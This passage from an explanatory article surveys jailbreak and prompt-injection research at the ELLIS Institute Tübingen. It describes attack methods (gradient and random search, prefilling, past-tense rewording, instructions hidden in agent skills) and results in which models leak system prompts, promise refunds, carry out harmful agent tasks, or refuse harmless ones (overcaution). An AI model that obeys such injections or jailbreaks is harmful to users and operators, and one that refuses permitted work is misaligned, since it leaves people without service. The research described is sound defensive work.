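# Jailbreak and safety research at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

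## The institute, its two research groups and the terms they use

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a non-profit institute for artificial intelligence research in south-west Germany. Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko lead two of its thirteen research groups. Among other things, both groups look for ways to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act against their safety training. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. The researchers also measure how often these methods work and try to explain why.

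ELLIS stands for European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers that began in 2018 and now has more than 40 units in 14 countries. The Tübingen institute, the network's first, launched in July 2023. The Hector Foundation endowed it with 100 million euros, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*. Theresia Bauer, the science minister of the state of Baden-Württemberg, promised 25 million euros from public funds, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*.

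The institute is legally a separate company, but its staff overlap heavily with those of two neighbours: the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which belongs to Germany's Max Planck Society for basic research, and the Tübingen AI Center, which the university and the Max Planck institute run together. Bernhard Schölkopf, the ELLIS institute's scientific director, is also a director at the Max Planck institute, and almost all the group leaders have a second affiliation at one of the two. Geiping and Andriushchenko are affiliated with both, so their papers can list three Tübingen affiliations for each of them.

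### The two groups

Geiping came to Tübingen after time at the University of Maryland and the University of Siegen. His Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning group, a joint group of the ELLIS and Max Planck institutes, started in October 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Research Overview* argues that anyone who trains a modern language model has to deal with safety and efficiency together, for instance by finding a training method that leaves the model with less memorised text, or a way to watermark its output without making it perform worse. The group studies jailbreaks early in this work, when it measures a system's flaws before anyone tries to fix them. Geiping does not assume that they can be fixed. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning* includes among its guiding questions "Can we ever make these models 'safe', and how do we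 define this?"

Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group is younger, having begun on 1 September 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. It started with a particular interest in agents, which are language models that take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The group also set out to test AI systems rigorously, inform the public about their risks and understand how models generalise from their training data.

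That last aim bears directly on jailbreaks. In *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, a talk from his first week in the post, Andriushchenko (2025) started from a well-known weakness of image classifiers. A model can classify a picture as a cat with 92% confidence and then, after a very slight change to the picture, classify it as a vending machine with 99% confidence. He argued that the guardrails of language models are brittle in a similar way. He also listed questions he considered open: how a developer can get a model to comply reliably with a written specification, whether a guarantee of robustness would even mean anything for a language model, and what to do about open-weight models, which people can download and retrain until the guardrails are gone.

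Andriushchenko works closely with the companies whose models he tests. In the Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko* he mentions red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for both OpenAI and Anthropic. This work is slightly at odds with his 2025 talk, in which he said academia should provide an independent picture of AI, though a researcher who wants to test a model before its release has to get it from the company that made it. He was also one of three chapter leads for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts wrote for the UK government. The priorities he gives in MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*, an advertisement for junior researchers who want him as a mentor, include automating AI research, both as a risk and as a way of getting safety work done, but do not include jailbreaks by name.

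The groups share a building and some of their people. Both group leaders advise Alexander Panfilov, a doctoral student since May 2024. He has written papers with them on whether stronger models are harder to jailbreak, models that only pretend to comply with harmful requests, and an AI agent that invents new attack algorithms. A workshop accepted the first of these papers in July 2025, so the collaboration began before Andriushchenko's group existed.

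In the summer of 2026 Geiping and Andriushchenko also taught a course at the University of Tübingen with Sahar Abdelnabi, a security researcher from Microsoft who had opened her own group at the institute in October 2025. Geiping's announcement, *AI Safety*, lists the course as running from 13 April to 20 July for master's students. The syllabus in the university's course description, also titled *AI Safety*, runs from jailbreaks and prompt injections to methods for keeping control of more capable systems. Students had to pass both a project and a closed-book exam.

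Some of the work associated with these names was done partly or wholly outside Tübingen. Andriushchenko's best-known jailbreak papers are from 2024, when he was at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) and *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) both list EPFL as every author's affiliation. Nicolas Flammarion had supervised Andriushchenko's doctorate there. Geiping was already in Tübingen when he led the study *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024), but all five of his co-authors were at the University of Maryland.

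### The terms, with a travel assistant as the example

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that books trips. Pupils discover it and start asking it to write their homework, so the company trains it to refuse. A homework essay hurts nobody, which makes it a convenient stand-in for the requests about weapons and fraud in real tests. (The idea is borrowed: Geiping and colleagues mention a travel agent that users repurpose for homework, as a mild case of what can go wrong.)

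A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is. The numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities are its weights, and training changes them. In **safety training**, which researchers also call refusal training or safety alignment, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people compare the model's answers and rewards the kind they prefer. The travel company, for example, might collect a few hundred homework requests and pair each with a polite refusal.

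There are endless ways to ask for an essay on the French Revolution. The company cannot collect them all, so it has to hope that the assistant will generalise from the requests it saw in training to the ones it did not see. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that safety training as a whole depends on generalising from a few examples of each harmful request, because no developer can write down every version.

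A **jailbreak** is an input designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite two explanations for why jailbreaks work, both proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2023. In the first, the model's goals compete. If a company trains an assistant to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse homework requests, a pupil can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In the second, the safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities do. If the assistant can read Latin but its safety training included only English homework requests, it may comply with a request in Latin.

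Both EPFL papers put the attacker's problem in one line. Given a request *R*, find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *R*) = YES.

LLM(*P*) is the text the model returns for the prompt *P*. The **judge** is the model or rule that decides whether this text counts as a successful jailbreak for *R*. The formula doesn't require *P* to look like *R*, so the pupil can send the assistant any prompt that gets an essay back.

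The **attack success rate** is the share of test requests on which an attack gets the unwanted behaviour. If a pupil tries an attack on 50 homework assignments and gets 40 essays, the rate is 80%. The rate depends heavily on how researchers count, including how many attempts they allow. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded harmful requests in the past tense, the attack succeeded on 57% of them at the first attempt against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. When they made 20 attempts per request and counted a single unsafe answer as a success, the rate was 88%. Geiping and colleagues use the term differently. For each attack, they sampled 50 answers and averaged how much of a chosen target text appeared in them, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from the EPFL papers.

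The choice of judge matters at least as much. The crudest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and an attack counts as successful if none of them appears in the answer. Researchers used this method widely in 2023, including in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Geiping co-wrote. If the travel assistant responds to a request for a homework essay by suggesting a weekend in Paris, the answer counts as a jailbreak because it contains none of the phrases, even though the assistant didn't write the essay. If the assistant says "I'm sorry" and then writes the essay, the attack is wrongly counted as a failure. The usual alternative is to have another language model grade the answer.

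Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran three judges on the same experiment, with 100 harmful requests and 20 rewordings of each. Two of the judges were language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, and the third was a list of phrases. These are the success rates they reported for two OpenAI models of the time:

| Judge | GPT-4o mini, direct request | GPT-4o mini, past tense | GPT-4o, direct request | GPT-4o, past tense |
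|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1% | 83% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1% | 66% | 1% | 65% |
| List of phrases | 34% | 80% | 13% | 73% |

The jump is large with all three judges, but its size depends on the judge. The 34% in the bottom row is mostly an artefact, because GPT-4o mini scores 1% with both language-model judges on the same kind of undisguised request.

A capable judge model can still count too many answers as successes. When the two authors tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, GPT-4 as judge counted the attack as successful on 84% of requests for one model and 78% for the other. The authors read the answers and found many that would be of little use to an attacker, such as general advice on how to write an article when the request was for the article itself. Whether such answers count as jailbreaks depends partly on the definition, and a yes-or-no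 verdict doesn't show that ambiguity.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a **white-box attack**, the attacker has the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. In a **black-box attack**, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like a pupil using the travel company's chat window. Some services give slightly more access than this by returning a little information about the model's calculations along with the text.

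People can look for jailbreaks by hand, trying one wording after another. Automated attacks search for text that makes a chosen reply more likely. The standard white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), guides the search with the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would shift the probability of that reply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The text it finds usually looks like gibberish. The work became famous because text found on small open-weight models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. It worked on up to 84% of requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude. Keeping the weights secret therefore did not by itself protect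 a model from white-box methods.

Those figures are out of date. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried ready-made GCG text from another model, and it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the same judge. A low success rate for a familiar attack therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, because the developer may only have dealt with that attack.

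This is why researchers use **adaptive attacks**, which they design for the particular model or defence under test. If the travel company adds a filter that blocks the word "homework", a fair test has to include pupils who know about the filter and write "assignment" instead. In their paper on adaptive attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues tailored the attack to each model but not to each request. They argue that no single fixed method can measure robustness across all models.

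A **threat model** is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do, which the researcher has to settle in advance. For the travel assistant, it might say that the pupil wants a complete essay, knows nothing about the inside of the model, and may send twenty messages, all in readable language. The last condition rules out most of the gibberish that an automated search produces, which would otherwise be a legitimate attack. Two papers with different threat models can therefore report very different success rates for the same model and both be correct. Geiping, Panfilov and colleagues later proposed a common threat model that admits only text reasonably close to what people write, so that researchers could compare attacks on equal terms.

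In **prompt injection**, instructions hidden in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task. The user may be innocent, whereas in the cases so far the user has been the attacker. Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to compare three hotels, and the assistant reads the hotels' websites. One owner has hidden a line in his page that tells any AI system reading it to recommend his hotel and leave out the others. Refusal training is not much help here, since recommending hotels is what the assistant is for. The customer's request and the owner's hidden line both reach the model as text, and the model has to tell whose instructions to follow. According to the Tübingen AI Center, Abdelnabi co-wrote the first paper to identify the problem in applications built on language models.

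Developers have made some progress since. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection success rates had been falling as training methods improved, and that developers were combining several safeguards to limit the damage if one failed. But attacks can do more harm when a model can do more. A travel assistant that only talks can, at worst, give bad advice. In early 2024, Geiping and colleagues had already described a worse case, in which an assistant that reads and answers its owner's email receives a malicious message, forwards the whole inbox to the sender and then deletes the evidence.

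## Geiping's study of coerced models and the later tests of agents

*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, which Geiping and colleagues published in February 2024, includes the example of the email assistant that forwards its owner's inbox to a stranger. Earlier research on automated attacks had concentrated on getting models to answer harmful requests. Geiping and colleagues asked whether anyone can confine a language model at all, or whether users who can type anything can make it produce any output it is technically able to produce. An attacker might also want to break other restrictions, such as a company's rule that its chatbot must keep its instructions secret or never promise a refund.

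The researchers wrote all of these attacks as one optimisation problem:

*x*\* = arg min over *x* in *X* of E[ *L*(*c*₁ ⊕ *x* ⊕ *c*₂ ⊕ *t*) ]

Here *x* is the attack text, a sequence of tokens from an allowed set *X*, which might contain only Chinese characters or only punctuation. The text before the attack is *c*₁, the text after it is *c*₂, and *t* is the output the attacker wants. The sign ⊕ joins the pieces together. The loss *L* typically shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write *t*. E is the average over many contexts, which is used because a text that works in one conversation may fail in the next. If the average loss is low, the attack has a good chance of working in conversations that weren't used in the search. The team mostly searched with GCG, the gradient-guided method from 2023.

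The team mainly attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters. It was small enough to attack quickly, and Meta had tuned it extensively for safety. The team also gave it a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that Meta had recently dropped because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

In the simplest test, the attack tried to make the model reply with a fixed series of random numbers. Putting 256 tokens of gibberish in the user's message raised the probability of that reply from 0% to 100%. A version of the model with 70 billion parameters behaved similarly. Because random numbers are harmless, the test shows whether an attack can control the model's output, separately from whether that output is harmful.

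### What the attacks made the model do

Some attacks extracted hidden system prompts. The researchers instructed the model never to reveal its system prompt, then searched for a text that would make it repeat any system prompt, including ones not used in the search. Their most successful text recovered 90% of the hidden prompt on average. A variant also made the model write a command to an imaginary email tool that would have sent the prompt to the attacker, and it succeeded 55% of the time.

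Other attacks misdirected people or businesses. The team set up a car dealership chatbot and told it repeatedly not to give refunds. Under attack, it offered a full refund and asked for the customer's bank details. This worked every time on the 7-billion-parameter model, and a variant worked 41% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model. In another attack, a user pastes in Chinese text for translation and gets back a link chosen by the attacker. The text is gibberish, but a user who can't read Chinese wouldn't notice.

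An attacker can also waste an operator's computing resources. One attack raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019, although a stricter limit on reply length would have prevented this. In attacks on control instructions, the team targeted the special token that ends a model's reply and found short texts that made the model stop immediately, whatever the conversation had been about. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through a job. The team also speculated that people might one day use such an attack to shut down an agent they had lost control of.

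In the remaining category, jailbreaks, the model swore and, in one example, spread false claims with a success rate of 83%. In one failed jailbreak, the researchers searched for text that would make a list of common refusals unlikely, and the model started refusing in Shakespearean English. A judge that checks for set phrases would have counted this as a success because the wording was not on the list.

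### Why the attacks worked

Geiping and colleagues give several explanations, based on the attack texts that the search produced. One is confusion over who is speaking. A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single text, with markers separating the user's words from its own. Some attacks resembled these markers or left a bracket open, and the model continued as if it were finishing the user's message.

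Many attacks also looked like computer code. A model that has learned to complete programs may follow the program's logic rather than the model's safety training. This is hard to fix because people want assistants that can program. A third group of attacks used tokens that were rare in the training data and had unpredictable effects. The authors thought developers could remove these tokens by checking the model's vocabulary more carefully.

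None of these mechanisms was essential. Attacks that avoided code-like tokens were less effective at revealing system prompts, but they still worked, so a developer who blocked one mechanism would still be vulnerable to the others.

The paper also cites a theorem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

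*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* is the model's probability distribution over text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A second quantity, β, measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. If the ill-behaved part writes a text, each further sentence is evidence that it came from that part, and β is a lower limit on the average strength of this evidence. Behaviour gets a score from −1 to +1, and γ is a negative score that the ill-behaved part's average never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The theorem is that, for any α above zero, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε, and that this prompt needs a length of only

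(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

Each sentence in the style of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in that part's favour by roughly e to the power β. Suppose α is about two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If the ill-behaved part were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence. These values of α and β fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

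The theorem gives a reason to expect that models will remain open to attack if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it. It does not show that real models meet its assumptions. Nobody knows how to separate a model into the two components, so Wolf and colleagues used models they had fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. Their prompts were also ordinary sentences that pushed the model towards a general trait, such as being disagreeable, which is quite different from using gibberish to obtain one exact series of digits. Geiping and colleagues found that longer targets needed longer attacks, which loosely fits the theorem, but the attack may have to grow faster than the target. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and an operator can add filters or limit the length of prompts.

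Geiping and colleagues concluded that operators should treat any output a model generates from user input as insecure, and that "there might be no fix". Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, since they attacked small open models with full access to the weights and did not optimise attacks against commercial systems. Some of the best models are now much harder to attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts to misuse them for high-risk purposes, but that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

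### Agents and harmful requests

Geiping and colleagues acknowledged that a coerced chatbot could do little damage in early 2024. They expected this to change once models could act, with model-controlled robots as an extreme case. They also noted that similar attacks on image classifiers had remained broadly unsolved since researchers first described them. If companies had to solve the problem before releasing autonomous agents, they wrote, such agents might be further away than people believed.

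Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with one that uses a web browser in January 2025. Andriushchenko listed both in his 2025 talk and argued that giving a model access to someone's computer, files and financial information increases the potential for intentional and accidental harm. He has co-written three benchmarks that test agents for such harm, which together cover harmful users and prompt injection.

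*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose users make harmful requests. The researchers, mainly from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and variations brought the total to 440. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a specific order. The tools are imitations, so no email leaves the test environment.

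The harm score is the share of a task that the agent completes, according to a checklist written for that task. Another language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is really about a passport. This scoring avoids crediting a jailbreak that stops the refusals but leaves the agent too confused to do anything. The researchers gave the agents each task directly, then again with a jailbreak. Andriushchenko had developed the jailbreak for chatbots, and it needed only minor changes.

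| Model (2024) | Harm score, direct request | Refusals, direct request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o refused only about half of the plainly harmful tasks even without a jailbreak. The paper suggests that safety training for conversation may not fully carry over to agents. The jailbreak left the agents' abilities largely intact. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the same tasks.

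Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5%, but barely changed Mistral Large 2's. The researchers caution that they had optimised the jailbreak without this instruction, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

Newer results on AgentHarm are mixed. *Enmo Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the harmful tasks but refused 78% of the harmless versions, which the models of 2024 had almost never refused. The sample was only 25 items per benchmark, but a model that refuses so many legitimate tasks does not reliably distinguish them from harmful ones. xAI's figures for its Grok models got worse. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 14% for answering harmful AgentHarm tasks with reasoning switched on and 4% without it, while the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a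 "violation rate" of 30%. The new term may mean that xAI also changed how it calculates the rate.

### Agents on a desktop computer

The second benchmark, OS-Harm (Kuntz, Andriushchenko and five others, 2025), tests agents that operate a desktop computer. It covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and harm that the agent causes without anyone intending it. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) reused 150 of OS-Harm's recorded runs, which people had already labelled as safe or unsafe.

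They compared a language model that read the record of what the agent did and said with one that inspected the computer afterwards. Both judges gave a verdict on 147 runs, of which 61 were harmful. The first caught 67% of the harmful runs and the second 64%. Each caught some that the other missed, so flagging a run whenever either judge objected caught 77%. The judge that inspected the computer also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of the 86 harmless runs, while the judge that read the record flagged 6. The human labellers had worked from the record alone, so they may have missed harm that was visible only on the computer.

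In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to use a computer and found that capability training alone did not teach it to avoid attacks reliably. After they also trained it for safety, it avoided 64% of the attacks in OS-BLIND, a related benchmark in which the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from the situation.

An agent can also have a low rate of harm because it does not complete tasks, rather than because it is careful. *SEAM* (2026) gives agents tasks whose harm becomes apparent only from what is on the screen. Five proprietary models carried out the harmful action far less often than open-weight agents did. But three of the five completed only between 24% and 66% of the matching harmless tasks, which explains part of their low rates.

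### Instructions hidden in an agent's skills

The third benchmark, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), covers prompt injection through skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a specialised job, such as making presentations. Users often download skills from strangers and seldom read them closely. *Skill-Inject* hides malicious instructions in 23 skills and pairs them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko are among its authors.

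Many defences against prompt injection are designed to separate instructions from data, so that a model ignores any command it finds in an email or on a website. That approach fails with a skill, because a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, and the agent has to work out which of them are bad.

In 76 of the test cases, the hidden line is an obviously harmful instruction, such as to delete all the files or encrypt them for ransom. In the other 126, whether the instruction is harmful depends on context. One skill, for example, contains an instruction to back up every document to an outside server, which might be company policy or might be theft. The researchers therefore ran these cases with no policy, with a policy that permitted the action, and with one that prohibited it.

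With no policy, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions, though the paper acknowledges that such cases are ambiguous. The failures were clearer when the policy prohibited the action. The three models for which the paper gives an average still obeyed the hidden instruction in 26% of cases, down from 47% without a policy. When the policy permitted the action, and obeying was therefore correct, they obeyed in 43% of cases, so permission did not increase compliance compared with having no policy.

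Agents also obeyed many of the obviously harmful instructions. The table shows how often they did so in a single run. It also shows how many injections succeeded at least once in five runs when the researchers varied the skill, the user's task and the position of the hidden line. The columns are only roughly comparable because the single runs covered 82 injections, the repeated runs covered 36, and the two sets used different judges.

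| Model | Single run | At least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, did better than Sonnet, so size did not predict robustness. A good score for refusing harmful users also does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Haiku did nothing harmful in the small AgentHarm sample but obeyed some hidden instructions that no user would want it to follow.

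These attacks were much simpler than those in Geiping's study. The hidden instructions were readable sentences, and nobody needed the model's weights to find them. The consequences could also be worse than a leaked system prompt or a promised refund, as Geiping and colleagues had expected of models that act. The tests took place in controlled environments, but Schmotz and colleagues cite a demonstration of a skill-based attack on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people were already using.

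They tried having language models screen skills before installation. The models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the malicious ones, but most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the company's policy allowed. They recommend giving each skill only the permissions it needs and requiring authorisation for actions that affect the outside world. They doubt that larger models or simple filters will solve the problem.

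Later work supports at least their concern about current agents. When *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) reran 139 of the pairings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the hidden action in 36% of them. It also finished the user's task in 80% of the cases where this could be measured, so a user can't tell from a completed task whether the agent did something else too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that hand-written skill files could still mislead the newer Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at high rates, though it does not claim that skills now in circulation are malicious. Developers' progress against other forms of prompt injection has also been uneven. On AgentDojo, which hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools, xAI reported an attack success rate of at most 5% for Grok 4.1 and 33% for Grok 4.20.

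The highest success rate is 89%, which *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports for an attack called POISE against GPT-5.2 on a 25-task subset of Skill-Inject. GPT-5.2 had followed only 18% of the obvious injections in the original single runs, but the tasks differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, Schmotz and colleagues had warned that their own attacks were simple and that injections tailored to one model and one task might succeed far more often.

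## Andriushchenko's adaptive attacks and how they fare against a text filter

Geiping's team had mostly attacked one small open-weight model. In April 2024, two months after that study, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion released their paper on adaptive attacks, which they also tested on the leading commercial models. They later extended the paper to cover newer ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their attacks on 50 harmful requests from an existing collection. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Their main results cover 14 models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, and the attacks succeeded on 100% of the requests for every model. On GPT-4 Turbo, which they list separately, the success rate was 96%.

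Andriushchenko's team tailored each attack to the model's weaknesses and the access its provider allowed. Most attacks combined a hand-written prompt with random search, which makes random changes to added text and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Unlike GCG, random search needs no gradients, so it can work with the limited information about word probabilities that OpenAI returned to its customers. Anthropic returned none, so for the Claude models the team either reused text found on GPT-4 or exploited a feature of Anthropic's service.

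### Why the fitting matters

The table compares the adaptive attacks with the best earlier published result from other researchers and with the team's standard prompt alone. The earlier results were measured on different sets of requests and sometimes by different judges, so only large gaps mean much.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Standard prompt alone | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 38% | 0% | 100% |
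| R2D2 | 61% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | none published | 0% | 100% |

R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to withstand GCG, which worked on only 6% of requests. The combination of methods that broke every Llama-2 model worked on only 12%. But R2D2 had learned to refuse one kind of prompt, a request followed by optimised text. When the team structured the prompt differently, it worked on 90% of requests without any search, and random search raised this to 100%. The same restructured prompt was less effective on Llama-2.

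A tester who had run only the standard attacks would have concluded that R2D2 was fairly safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a large collection of fixed attacks can lead testers to badly overestimate a model's robustness. But results from attacks adapted to a particular model are harder to compare, because a high success rate partly reflects the testers' effort and ingenuity.

Using what is known about a particular model also helps defenders. Entrants in a 2024 competition had to find a secret phrase that the organisers had hidden in each of five models during training. Adding the phrase to a request switched off that model's refusals. The team compared the five models to see which tokens training had altered most. This cut the candidate tokens from about 32,000 to fewer than 500 for one model and fewer than 70 for each of the others, few enough for random search to handle.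 Their entry won, although the phrases they found were generally somewhat weaker than the real ones.

### The doubtful result on Claude 2.1

The 100% result for Claude 2.1 doesn't hold up. When the researchers read the replies, they found that GPT-4, as the judge, had given top marks to many harmless ones in which the model agreed to help and then just copied an empty outline from the prompt. The judge that looks for set phrases made the same mistake.

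More attempts made this worse. The attack scored 14% on Claude 2.1 with one attempt per request, 64% with ten, and 100% with a hundred. Each attempt gives the attack another chance to work, but also gives the judge another chance to err, and one error is enough for the request to count as broken. Text borrowed from GPT-4 never worked on Claude 2.1, and the authors considered it the best protected of the models they tested.

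They rarely saw such errors on other models. They ran further judges on ten of their strongest attacks. Llama-3 70B agreed with GPT-4 throughout, and the lowest figure from any judge was 86%. They add that even a correct score of 10 out of 10 does not guarantee that the answer would help a criminal.

### What providers have closed

The team exploited prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's service that let customers write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continued. Developers used it for harmless purposes, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. An attacker could use it to start the reply past the point where the model would normally refuse. Text borrowed from GPT-4 failed completely on Claude 3 Opus, but prefilling combined with the team's prompt succeeded on every request.

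Anthropic has since removed prefilling from its newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary. The company does not present the removal as a security fix, but it knew about the risk, because its report on the safety tests of Claude Opus 4 included a section on susceptibility to prefilling. Models older than the 4.6 generation still accept prefilled replies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still lists as current. Two of the models that the team broke, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, went out of general service in 2026.

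Before the adaptive-attack paper was finished, OpenAI changed how a setting that let customers shift the probabilities its service reported worked. Two earlier attacks by other researchers had used this setting, and both stopped working after the change. Andriushchenko's random search did not depend on it.

Providers can make such changes only while they control the service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write the start of its reply, which the model then continues. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that prefilling therefore remains possible on all such models, whose main defense against it is their training.

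### Requests in the past tense

Adaptive attacks take expertise and many attempts. Later in 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked whether safety training could also fail against a simple attack. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with no added gibberish and no search. They were looking for a gap in how refusals generalise, rather than trying to build the strongest attack.

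GPT-4o was one of the worst affected, but the attack also worked on other companies' models. With GPT-4 as judge and 20 attempts per request, the success rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 74% on Google's Gemma-2 9B. It reached 98% on R2D2, so that model's training against GCG did not protect it here either. The rate was lowest on Llama-3 8B, at 27%, helped by a system prompt that encouraged refusals.

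The attack almost always succeeded on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain words that make them recognizable as harmful in any tense. It also did poorly on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

The past tense itself matters, not just the rewording. When the authors repeated the experiment in the future tense, success fell from 88% to 61% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest two possible reasons. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. Summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models give some support to the second explanation, because the models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful but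 answered it because it referred to the past. OpenAI's separate filter in front of these models was also less effective against the reworded requests, blocking 27% of them compared with 78% of the direct ones.

The o1 results also show how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the choice of attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey that ran a range of known jailbreaks against models released from 2023 to 2025, ranks o1-mini among the two most robust, with an average attack success rate of about 17%. The strongest attacks it tested almost never worked on that model. Yet past-tense questions had earlier worked on half of the requests to o1-mini, even according to Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge than GPT-4, though many of the answers were of limited use.

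#### Training the gap away

The authors then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each with a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs and ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also counted how often the model refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Success of past-tense requests | Harmless requests refused |
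|---|---|---|
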